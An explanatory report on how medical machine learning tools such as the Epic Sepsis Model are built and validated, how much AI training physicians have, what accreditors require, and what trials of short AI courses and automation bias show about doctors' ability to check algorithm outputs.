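# Physician training in machine learning and whether clinicians can audit medical algorithms

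## What checking a medical algorithm asks of a doctor

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate a patient's risk of getting worse, mark suspicious areas on scans, suggest diagnoses and draft notes. Most of these tools are machine learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data rather than from hand-written rules. The tools make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is review by the treating doctor, an arrangement commonly called "clinician in the loop". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they affect care, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026).

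A typical case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes, the software turns the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A doctor then has to accept the alert, which usually means blood cultures and antibiotics, or override it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the second version of the model through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis, so most alerts were false. A doctor cannot tell from the score alone whether a particular alert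 is true or false.

Most American doctors now work with some tool of this kind. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of respondents named at least one AI use in their practice. Another 9% were unsure what their practice had, and the association includes them in its headline figure of 81% reporting "awareness or use". Doctors averaged 2.3 uses each, up from 1.1 in 2023. These are self-reports, and the questionnaire changed between rounds, so the growth is less certain than the present level.

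Checking a medical algorithm can mean reading its code, testing it on many patients, or judging one output for one patient. These tasks are very different because of how models are made.

### How a model is built and where faults get in

A medical algorithm is built from examples, such as past hospital stays for a sepsis score or thousands of CT scans for a lung nodule reader. Shen, Kann and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician's Guide to the Machine Learning Galaxy*, point out that hospital records vary a good deal in reliability. A laboratory value has a clear meaning, while a billing code is tidy but often describes the patient poorly. A free-text note describes the patient more accurately, but it contains errors and needs processing before most models can use it. Scans differ by scanner, contrast agent and resolution.

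A subtler fault arises when something irrelevant happens to coincide with the right answer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* retells an old (and possibly embellished) story about a US Army model meant to spot armoured vehicles among trees. The model did well on one set of photographs but no better than chance on the next, because the first set showed vehicles only on a sunny day and empty forest only on a cloudy one. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* describes a medical equivalent, in which a model for a heart muscle disease trains on one hospital's images and learns to respond to quirks of that hospital's scanner.

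Each example needs a **label**, the answer that the model should reproduce. For a scan, an expert might mark a nodule as malignant or benign, or rate the suspicion from 1 to 5. Sepsis is harder to label. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic when organ function worsened by at least two points on a standard scale around the time of a suspected infection, which they defined as a doctor ordering a culture and giving at least two doses of antibiotics. So a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated counts as not having it. They used this definition to test the model, but a training label of the same type would miss the same patients. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a guide to research on children's intensive care records, advises caution with any outcome that depends on cultures or antibiotics, since the model may reproduce doctors' habits rather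 than the course of the disease.

**Training code** is the program that cleans the data, selects the inputs and fits the model. A well-known mistake is to include information recorded after the event, or after a doctor already suspected it. The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics is usually already worried about infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for that version's poor results elsewhere.

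**Weights.** Fitting means adjusting numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The first Epic version was a logistic regression, which has the general form

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is an input such as heart rate and each b is a weight. Anyone with the list of weights can at least see which inputs push the score up. The second version adds together the outputs of many decision trees, and a modern image reader may have millions of weights, none of which means much by itself. The typical fault here is overfitting: the weights match accidents of the training examples and do worse on new patients. No line of code looks wrong when this happens.

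**Threshold.** A score becomes an alert only when somebody picks a cut-off. The key measure is sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the tool correctly flags. Plain accuracy will not do for rare conditions. About 3% of the encounters in the Epic study involved sepsis, so a model that never flagged anybody would be right 97% of the time and useless. (Shen and colleagues give the example of a model which predicts that nobody will ever win the lottery.)

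Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the number of false alarms. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* sets no thresholds for its models because the choice is clinical, operational and ethical. The choice also depends on the hospital. To reach the same 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues had to set the Epic threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. By the reported rates, about 41 of every 1,000 Michigan encounters involve sepsis. Even at a threshold of 14, the tool flags about 25 of those and misses 16, and it also flags about 163 patients who do not have sepsis.

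**Deployment.** Finally, the hospital connects the model to its own records and patients. If these differ from the training examples, performance can drop without warning, a problem called distributional shift. All four health systems had refitted the second Epic version to their own historical records before switching it on, but results still varied widely and were weaker at the two sites that each consisted of a single referral hospital. In the first hour of care, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count comes back, and at Michigan 30% of the encounters with sepsis met the criteria during that gap. Even a correct prediction can be of little use, since it may arrive too late, concern something nobody can prevent, or repeat what the clinician already knows, as *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* observes.

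### Three different jobs

*Code review* is reading a program's source code to find faults. A *performance audit* tests the tool on many cases with known answers, overall and by patient group. A *local validation* is a performance audit that a hospital does with its own patients and data. *Output review* is a clinician's check of a single output before acting on it.

| Task | What the checker must see | Skill | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
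|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Source code for preparing data, training and deployment | Programming, statistics | Inputs from after the event, wrong units, a badly defined label | How the fitted weights behave on real patients |
| Performance audit | Outputs and correct answers for many cases, with age, sex and other group data | Study design, statistics | Low sensitivity, too many false alarms, weak results in one group or hospital | The cause of a failure; errors in the answer key itself |
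| Output review | One output, the patient, and ideally the grounds for the output | Clinical judgement | An output that does not fit this patient | Error rates; patients whom the tool never flagged |

Code review can catch flaws like the antibiotics problem, which a competent reader would find in the list of inputs. But this only works if the manufacturer shows the code, and the Epic model is proprietary. Even with the code, a reader could not tell that Michigan needs a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37, because finding those thresholds required patient data.

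Wong and colleagues audited the model using scores, outcomes and patient characteristics, without its source code. They also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no large gaps beyond what differing rates of sepsis would explain. But an audit's results can depend heavily on how the scores are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), evaluated the same Epic model in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. It reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Wong and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from between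 0.82 and 0.92 to between 0.72 and 0.83. Both methods are valid, but the first measures whether the tool picks out the right patients at some point in their stay, while the second measures how informative a given score is at a given moment, which is mostly what a doctor looking at an alert cares about.

Output review works differently because the doctor can examine the patient, which the model can't do. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may go through needless and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify the decision, and if she is wrong, she delays a cancer diagnosis and is exposed to liability. Her own examination may well be the better evidence, but the disagreement doesn't establish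 who is right, and one case is almost no evidence of how often the tool errs.

Experience with many individual outputs is a poor substitute for an audit. A Michigan doctor who dismissed every sepsis alert would be right about 87% of the time, and might grow confident in this policy even though it dismisses every case the tool correctly flagged. Patients the tool missed generate no alert, so the doctor has no output to review for them.

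Another difficulty is psychological. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January, distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. Sepsis alerts are designed for urgent situations, in which the agency says the bias grows because there is too little time to weigh other information.

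### Which tools, and who else checks them

Most clinical AI tools are predictive risk scores, image readers or large language models (LLMs). LLMs are trained on text and answer questions, draft notes or suggest diagnoses in ordinary language. These three kinds of tool differ greatly in how much they are checked before they reach the doctor.

In the United States, regulation depends on whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from that definition if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work from ordinary medical information, must offer a professional recommendations rather than directives, and must let that professional independently review the basis for them.

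Image readers fail the first condition, so they are devices. They make up most of the devices on the FDA's public list of AI products. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, of which 1,094 were in radiology. About 96% went through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Doctors cannot tell from this equivalence how well a tool will perform on their own hospital's patients.

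The FDA treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, along with scores for the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules for a longer-range cardiovascular score based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Toro-Tobon notes that, in practice, hospitals often develop emergency department scores locally, and these often go unregulated.

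LLMs get the least outside scrutiny. Many are general-purpose products, and Toro-Tobon describes generative AI in primary care as often unregulated. The FDA guidance gives no example of a chatbot or of software that writes up a visit, but it does cover some related functions. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or that summarises a radiologist's findings, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the result. The same software becomes a device if it analyses the scan itself.

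Doctors' use of AI is concentrated in this lightly regulated area. In the American Medical Association survey, 39% used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it for help with diagnosis. The survey did not record which technology doctors used for each task, but summarising and drafting are typical LLM tasks. Reviewing the output is often the main check on these uses, and the output is prose, with no threshold to adjust and often no single right answer to score it against.

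The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge software that falls outside its device rules. They should know what the tool is for, what inputs it uses, whether any were missing for this patient, what data it was developed on and how it performed in validation studies. In one of the agency's examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites proposes follow-up after a mammogram. It still counts as a device because the manufacturer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the datasets or the variables that drove each recommendation. The FDA assumes that a doctor given this information could tell whether the training population resembles her own patients. That takes some AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what these tools can and cannot do and how to question their outputs, but 27% of physicians in the American Medical Association survey reported no AI training from any source.

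## How much computing and AI training doctors have

The finding that 27% of doctors had no AI training comes from one question, which 1,419 of the survey's 1,692 doctors answered in January and early February 2026. The American Medical Association asked them to "rate how much training you have had in AI from various sources" and listed eight sources: medical school, residency (the years of supervised practice after medical school), continuing education courses, professional societies, employers, AI companies, undergraduate study, and other master's or doctoral programmes. The other 73% had some training from at least one of these. Of that group, 11% said they had "a lot" from any source, or about 8% of everyone who answered.

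Roughly 65% of the doctors have had some training but not a lot, and it is hard to know what they learned because the published results don't give its hours or content. The most common source was the employer. An employer's session might teach doctors how to question a risk score, or it might only show them how to start a recording in note-writing software. AI companies are also listed as a source, so a product demonstration could count as training. Doctors seem to think little of training from these companies. When the association asked how they would like to receive training, only 14% chose the companies, the least popular of nine options. The most popular, at 49%, was to include it in training on the electronic health record. A "live sandbox environment" where doctors could experiment with tools, chosen by 39%, was the option closest to practice in testing one.

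Participation was voluntary, and doctors who care about AI were presumably more likely to respond, so the true share without training may be above 27%. The association gives figures for three practice settings and two age groups. The share with any training ranges from 55% to 79% across these groups and varies more by setting than by age.

Nearly all respondents (92%) wanted more training. Most also wanted influence over which tools their practice adopts, with 55% wanting to be consulted and another 30% wanting responsibility for putting the tools in place. 88% thought it important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. Most doctors seem to expect someone else to audit a tool's performance and want a say in the decisions that follow.

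### Programming

AI literacy does not include programming, so it does not show whether doctors can read code. A doctor can know that a sepsis score misses patients without being able to follow the program behind it. To review the code, she would have to read the language the developers used, which in machine learning is usually Python.

Figures on doctors' computing and AI training are scarce and not recent. In an older survey of 223 Spanish radiologists, 71.7% did not know the term Python, 2.2% had used it occasionally and 0.9% used it regularly. Radiologists should be among the doctors most likely to have come across it, since most FDA-authorised AI devices are for radiology. The survey covers only one specialty in one country, and more doctors have probably heard of Python since. But finding a fault in somebody else's training code takes more than having heard of the language, so the relevant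 figure for code review is the roughly 3% who had ever used it. Growing public interest in AI would not necessarily raise that figure by much.

Newer surveys tend to cover AI use and training but not programming. The American Medical Association's results contain nothing on it. Its list of training sources includes master's and doctoral programmes, where some doctors learn to program, but the association gives no separate figure for them. The share of doctors who could read a model's code in 2026 is therefore unclear. It is probably still small, since medical schools can keep their accreditation without teaching programming.

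### What doctors and students say they know

*The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a survey of 941 physicians at American teaching institutions, 557 of them residents. Asked whether their health system permitted AI in clinical practice, 51.6% were unsure and about a third said it did not. The remaining 146 said it did, and 77 of them were using it. Among the doctors who were unsure or had no permission, 81.9% said they would use AI if they could.

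The paper suggests that the uncertainty may arise because the term "artificial intelligence" is vague, which seems plausible. A doctor whose record system already produced sepsis scores might not think of them as AI. The answers date from January to November 2023, and doctors have become surer since. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of doctors unsure which AI uses their practice offered fell from 18% in 2024 to 9% in 2026, although the question was different.

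The large 2023 survey asked seven questions about AI, covering use, intentions, incentives and worries, but it did not measure knowledge. The most common worry was that AI would make clinical errors (78.9%), followed by the worry that it would repeat human biases (62%). When asked what would encourage them to use AI, 81.1% chose proof that it works in practice and 72.6% chose a better fit with their daily work. An audit that compares an AI's performance across patient groups directly addresses the worries about errors and bias, but a doctor can have these worries without knowing how to measure bias.

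The sample is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many doctors saw the survey. The researchers emailed the coordinators of 4,405 residency programmes and asked them to pass it on, but only 645 confirmed that they had.

A much larger survey from China has less of this problem. *AI Literacy Among Chinese Medical Students* (Li, Tsuei and Wu, 2026) used answers from 80,355 students at 109 medical schools, slightly over half of those in the country. The survey took place in 2024 and had a response rate of 73.9%. Students rated their proficiency as low, medium or high in four areas: basic AI concepts, machine learning tools, analysis that combines several types of medical data, and ethics. The average score was 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, where answering "medium" throughout would give 50. On a separate scale for how much students used AI in their studies and writing, the average was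 only 32.5.

Oddly, the students rated their knowledge of AI highly but used it little. They may have learned about it in lectures with little chance to try it, or they may have overrated themselves, which is easy for someone who has never had to make a machine learning tool work. Students in the clinical phase of their degree rated their knowledge lower than those in the preclinical phase, perhaps because they had been taught less about AI or because contact with patients had made them more modest. The self-ratings are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and the results cover students rather than practising doctors.

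Results were different among practising doctors at one hospital in Oman. In *Physicians' Knowledge, Perceptions and Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, 146 of the 300 doctors approached at Sultan Qaboos University Hospital responded. Of these, 89.0% had no prior AI training, yet 65.1% called themselves familiar with AI and 70.5% had used ChatGPT. Only 16 respondents had any training, so at least 79 of the 95 who felt familiar with AI had none. The contrast with the American 27% may reflect the place and the sample, since the survey covered a single hospital and more than half the respondents were junior doctors. It may also reflect the question, because a list of eight possible sources prompts people to remember a webinar that they would leave out of a yes-or-no answer.

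Neither the two American surveys nor the Chinese one tested what doctors knew. A fair test question might be how likely a patient is to have sepsis if a tool with a sensitivity of 60% flags her. Sensitivity alone is not enough to answer this. At Michigan, where the second version of the Epic model had that sensitivity, the answer was about 13%, so a doctor who said 60% would be too high by a factor of more than four. A doctor with no AI training could get this right when one with "a lot" got it wrong, because the reasoning is the same as for any blood test or scan. In this respect, the surveys may understate how prepared doctors are to audit algorithms. Medical schools already teach how researchers conduct and evaluate clinical studies, and much of that helps with reading a performance audit, though not with reading code.

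### Why schools teach so little of it

The most detailed account of what medical schools offer is rather out of date. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (Ichikawa, Olsen et al., 2025) surveyed the deans and student presidents of 32 American osteopathic colleges. These colleges teach about 28% of the country's medical students and award the DO, which qualifies physicians just as the more common MD does. Fifteen deans replied. One college had compulsory student training on generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), which covered only ethics. None offered an elective. Of the 14 colleges without compulsory training, three had a working group on the subject, eight had only discussed it informally, and three were doing nothing.

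These answers date from July to September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Later writers sometimes overlook this. Kirchberger's *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), for example, cites the work as "a 2025 survey". The questions also covered only generative AI, so a college that taught its students about risk scores or image readers but not chatbots would have counted as offering no training.

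Schools have almost certainly started teaching more about AI since then, although the evidence is weak. The American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine (AACOM) surveyed 715 faculty members at 49 institutions in 2025. According to AACOM's *Strategic Overview & Phases of AI in OME*, more than six in ten were using AI at least weekly, and 48.5% intended to bring it into their teaching within a year. They may not follow through, and a lecturer who drafts slides with a chatbot isn't necessarily teaching students to question one. OnlineMedEd, a company that sells courses to medical students, cites a study in which coverage of AI in the curriculum rose from about 24% in May 2024 to 77% in February 2025. Even if those figures are right, "coverage" could mean a single lecture.

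Lack of time is the most obvious obstacle to teaching AI. Ichikawa and colleagues describe the curriculum as already crowded and propose fitting AI into existing lessons, for example when students learn to find and evaluate scientific papers. AI also competes with subjects that have powerful supporters. In August 2025 the US health and education secretaries, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Linda McMahon, wrote to demand "concrete curricula overhauls" on nutrition. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits the country's MD programmes, was then redrafting its curriculum standard. Slides from LCME (2025) record that it added a separate provision to the draft to mention nutrition explicitly. AI received only a clause in the provision on patient care.

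A second obstacle is the shortage of teachers. Only five of the 15 osteopathic deans reported any generative AI training for faculty or administrators. Four of those five colleges covered how to use the technology, and four covered its benefits and limits. *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews 23 articles on AI teaching for American doctors, reports that early-career lecturers, who are best placed to teach AI, are often interested in it but may hesitate to teach students who could outpace them.

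Most AI teaching in medicine consists of isolated courses, workshops or lectures, with little to keep the knowledge from fading, according to a preprint by McGrath and colleagues. It also concentrates on specialties that work with images, such as radiology and ophthalmology. General practitioners get less, even though they will increasingly rely on AI for decision support. An earlier review that the preprint cites found only two papers describing a comprehensive AI curriculum framework for medicine, and one of those was just for ophthalmology. The preprint is limited because one person screened all the articles and because it would miss a school that teaches AI well but has never published anything about it.

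McGrath and colleagues then propose their own curriculum, which shows what a well-trained doctor would know. Alongside biostatistics, medical students would learn that a model's output is a probability based on patterns in data. They would also learn to recognise automation bias. Residents would practise checking AI outputs on the wards, while doctors already in practice would learn how to select and oversee tools. The skills include interpreting sensitivity and AUC, "without necessarily calculating them".

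The proposed curriculum is designed to close the training gap, but it does not include programming. Doctors would instead learn to value teamwork with data scientists and engineers. A doctor who mastered the curriculum would be well prepared to review an algorithm's output and could read an audit report critically. She still could not review the code, and she would need help to carry out an audit.

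### What accreditors require

An American medical school can currently award an MD without teaching anything about AI. The curriculum standard in LCME's *Functions and Structure* (2025), which applies to the 2026–27 academic year, does not mention AI. The standard calls for instruction in the scientific method and in critical judgement based on evidence, so a school could teach students to evaluate algorithms as part of that instruction, but it is not required to.

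This changes on 1 July 2027, when LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026) begins requiring schools to teach "understanding the appropriate use of artificial intelligence" and other new technologies in diagnosing and treating patients. The October 2025 draft called for education and experiential learning in the appropriate use of AI, without the word "understanding". The change is small, but a school could more easily satisfy the final wording with lectures. The requirement sets no number of hours and does not specify what a student must be able to do. The LCME draft for 2028–29 repeats the final wording exactly, and the comment period for that part has closed, so a more specific requirement is unlikely soon.

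The new rule will take a long time to affect patient care. Students who start a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will be the first to spend all of it under the requirement. They will graduate in 2031 and, after at least three years of residency, finish training in 2034 or later. The median doctor in the American Medical Association survey had been in practice for 20 years.

It is also not a common requirement for all American doctors. Osteopathic colleges follow separate standards from the Commission on Osteopathic College Accreditation (COCA), which put a revised version into effect on 1 July 2026 (COCA, 2026). The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the requirements for residency. On 8 September it published a proposed major revision of its general rules, *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), which would take effect on 1 July 2028. The text may still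 change, because the public can comment until 22 October, according to *ACGME New Program Requirements Released* (2026), a notice from CORD, an association of emergency medicine residency directors.

Schools that want to do more than the minimum can use a voluntary framework of AI skills for health professions education from MedBiquitous, a programme of the Association of American Medical Colleges. Several of the framework's domains concern the schools' own use of AI in admissions, assessment and research, which has little to do with checking a tool used in patient care.

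Kirchberger surveyed 524 American adults in November 2025 about doctors' training in AI. To trust a doctor's decision, 93.9% considered it "essential" or "very important" that the doctor had formal training in the limits and possible errors of the AI systems she used, and 85.1% wanted AI training to be compulsory in medical school. The sample came from a commercial panel and was about two-thirds male, so the exact figures mean little. Respondents were also likely to favor training because few people would say that they don't mind an untrained doctor. Yet 79.6% rated doctors' present skills with digital tools, such as electronic records and video consultations, as good or very good. Patients who see a doctor use a record system with ease may assume that she also knows when to distrust the score it displays.

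The school and residency rules come too late for doctors who have already finished residency. State licensing boards generally require a certain number of hours of continuing education but let doctors choose most of the topics, so doctors can study AI if it interests them but can usually skip it. Any other training depends on the employer. The American Medical Association suggests that the differences in training between practice settings may reflect employers' priorities and resources, which would put doctors in small practices at a disadvantage. Most practising doctors can realistically expect only a short course.

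## What short AI courses change in doctors' performance

A short course might teach doctors to get better answers from an AI tool or to notice when its answers are wrong. Hospitals that rely on doctors to catch errors need the second skill. But most studies in this area score doctors on how well they perform with the tool, and a doctor can score well by copying a good tool's answers.

The studies mainly use LLMs and vignettes, which are written patient cases for testing diagnostic reasoning. They test output review at most, so even excellent results would not show that a course prepares doctors for code review or a performance audit.

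### A 1.5-hour online course

Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (2026), studied 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries. Each doctor took a multiple-choice test on diagnosis, treatment and patient counselling, watched a 90-minute recorded course, and then took a similar test. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share of doctors who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

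These are big gains for an hour and a half of teaching, but the doctors could use ChatGPT (with OpenAI's GPT-4) only in the second test. Their scores may have risen because of what they learned, because they could ask the chatbot, or both.

The researchers ruled out one simpler explanation, that the second test was easier. About half the doctors started with each of two sets of questions and then switched, and scores on the two sets were similar. But switching the questions doesn't separate the effect of the course from that of the chatbot, because every doctor got both between the first test and the second.

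Qunaibi and colleagues argue that the chatbot alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since an earlier American trial found that doctors with unguided access to a chatbot did no better than doctors without it. This argument seems weak. The American trial asked for written reasoning about difficult cases, while this study used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers chose GPT-4 partly because GPT models do well on such questions. They also acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of the course. That seems right, because a doctor who learned nothing from the course would still have improved by copying every answer from the chatbot, as long as it was right more often than she was.

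The pattern of gains also fits the chatbot explanation. General practitioners started about 12 points behind internists and gained 10 points more, so the two groups finished close together. That is what one would expect if they were all consulting the same source. (A course that mostly helped weaker doctors could produce the same pattern, so this is only a hint.)

The course instructed doctors to examine the chatbot's answers and reasoning rather than accept them unchecked. The study measured scores, pass rates, time and attitudes, but not how often doctors overrode a wrong answer, so it does not directly show whether they followed this instruction. Doctors took about two minutes longer on the second test and spent more time on each correct answer. The researchers suggest that this may reflect more careful thinking, but typing a case into a chatbot and reading the reply also takes time.

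After the course and the second test, the share of doctors who believed that AI was right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment nearly tripled. The researchers welcome this, because doctors who distrust a good tool won't benefit from it. But doctors who expect the tool to be right have less reason to check it. If a course raises trust without improving the ability to spot errors, it could make doctors worse at reviewing AI output while raising their test scores.

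The results also may not apply to a hospital's whole staff. Of 1,665 eligible doctors who signed up, only 19.6% finished. They were unpaid volunteers with a median age of 31, and the researchers describe them as probably keener on AI than other doctors. The lead author prepared and presented the course, so another teacher might get different results.

If half the doctors had been free to use the chatbot in the first test as well, the researchers could have compared chatbot users before the course with chatbot users after it.

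### Access to GPT-4o among trained doctors

In a trial from the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, researchers gave licensed physicians 20 hours of training in how to use AI tools and recognise their mistakes. They then randomly assigned the physicians to use either conventional resources alone or conventional resources plus OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes.

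Fifty-eight physicians completed the trial described in the preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, later published in *Nature Health*. According to the preprint, physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 22.8 to 32.2.

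The gap is large and the interval is fairly narrow, so access to GPT-4o clearly helped these physicians with these cases. The comparison can't show what the training did, because both groups had it. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours of training for everyone and randomized only access to GPT-4o.

Even so, the preprint presents the result as evidence of a "critical need for AI education", and the university's announcement calls training in evaluating AI outputs essential. Training may be needed, but this trial can't show whether physicians without it would have gained less than 27.5 points, the same, or more.

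The main reason to credit the training is the contrast with the American trial that Qunaibi and colleagues mention. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American doctors in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and the other half could not use GPT-4. Nobody was trained to write prompts. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. The Lahore registration describes almost the same scoring.

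The American doctors, who had no AI training, had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the true difference could easily be zero. Training may not explain why the difference between doctors with and without a chatbot was larger among trained doctors, at 27.5 points.

| | United States, 2023 | Pakistan, 2024–25 |
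|---|---|---|
| AI training as part of the study | None | 20 hours |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with conventional resources | 74% | 42.6% |
| Score with the model available | 76% | 71.4% |
| Adjusted gain from access | 2 points | 27.5 points |
| Score of the model alone | 92% | About 83% |

The American scores are medians and the Pakistani ones are averages, so small differences between the columns mean little. Doctors who had a chatbot did about equally well in both countries. Nearly all of the contrast comes from doctors without one, who scored 74% in the United States and 42.6% in Pakistan. AI training is unlikely to explain why the Pakistani doctors without a chatbot scored so low. Harder cases, stricter graders or differences in the doctors' specialties and medical education are more plausible explanations.

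In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with access to an LLM got 77.5% of their diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without it. The students were diagnosing specialist cases, so their low score without the LLM isn't surprising, and it left a lot of room for the tool to help.

A better argument for the training is that doctors in Pakistan achieved a larger share of their potential gain than doctors in the United States. In Pakistan, GPT-4o alone scored roughly 39 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, and doctors with access to it closed about 70% of that gap. In the United States, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher, and doctors with access to it closed only about an eighth of the gap. Perhaps the training taught the Pakistani doctors when to rely on the model.

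This is possible, but doctors who are unsure of their own diagnosis also defer more readily, and deferring improves accuracy when the model is usually right. The American estimate is also imprecise, because the confidence interval for the 16 points runs from 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues separately analyzed doctors who already used LLMs more than once a month and might have gained some skill through practice. Access to an LLM raised their scores by an estimated 5 points and lowered those of less frequent users by 0.5, but both confidence intervals include zero and they overlap heavily.

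Changes to the tool can also raise scores, so a gain over the 2023 result does not have to come from a course. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the researchers built a custom version of GPT that compared its own assessment with the clinician's and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, close to the American doctors' score in the earlier trial. Those with the custom tool scored 82% when the clinician gave an opinion first and 85% when the AI did. The researchers credit the collaborative design for the improvement.

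A trial in three countries may help show how much the setting matters. According to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials, it enrolled 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands and compared those who had GPT-4o with those who relied only on their own knowledge. If the gains differ widely between countries under the same procedure, there will be even less reason to attribute the gap between Lahore and the United States to training.

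One result from Lahore is closer to output review. LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, says these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. This suggests that doctors can contribute something the model lacks. But a physician could outscore the model by proposing better follow-up tests, without having caught a wrong diagnosis. Untrained physicians might also have outperformed the AI in these cases.

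### Deliberate errors in the advice

Another trial from the same university tested whether trained doctors follow bad AI advice. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six vignettes in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could read GPT-4o's recommendation for each case or ignore it. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The other half saw the recommendations unaltered.

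In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. On the diagnosis they considered most likely, the two groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

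The errors probably did more damage on the flawed cases than these averages suggest, because only three of the six recommendations contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the drop on the flawed ones was about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice and so were unlikely to be misled by it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

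The errors were clinically significant, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians did not have to use the AI, and they had conventional resources to check it against. They presumably remembered that AI makes mistakes, since they had just spent part of a 20-hour course on the subject.

Training of this length did not remove automation bias. This is the firmest finding in any of the course studies, because the trial assigned the flawed advice at random and the graders did not know which physicians had received it. But the trial was small, and its tool was wrong in half of all cases, which is much worse than anything a hospital would knowingly use. Such frequent errors might be easier to catch because they make doctors suspicious, though they might also be harder to catch when no real patient is at risk.

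The trial can't show whether the training reduced the bias. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specifies that every physician takes the course and has access to AI advice, so there is no untrained group for comparison. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points from the same errors, the course halved the loss to 14. If they would have lost 14, the course had no effect, and if they would have lost only 8, it made things worse, perhaps by increasing physicians' trust in the tool.

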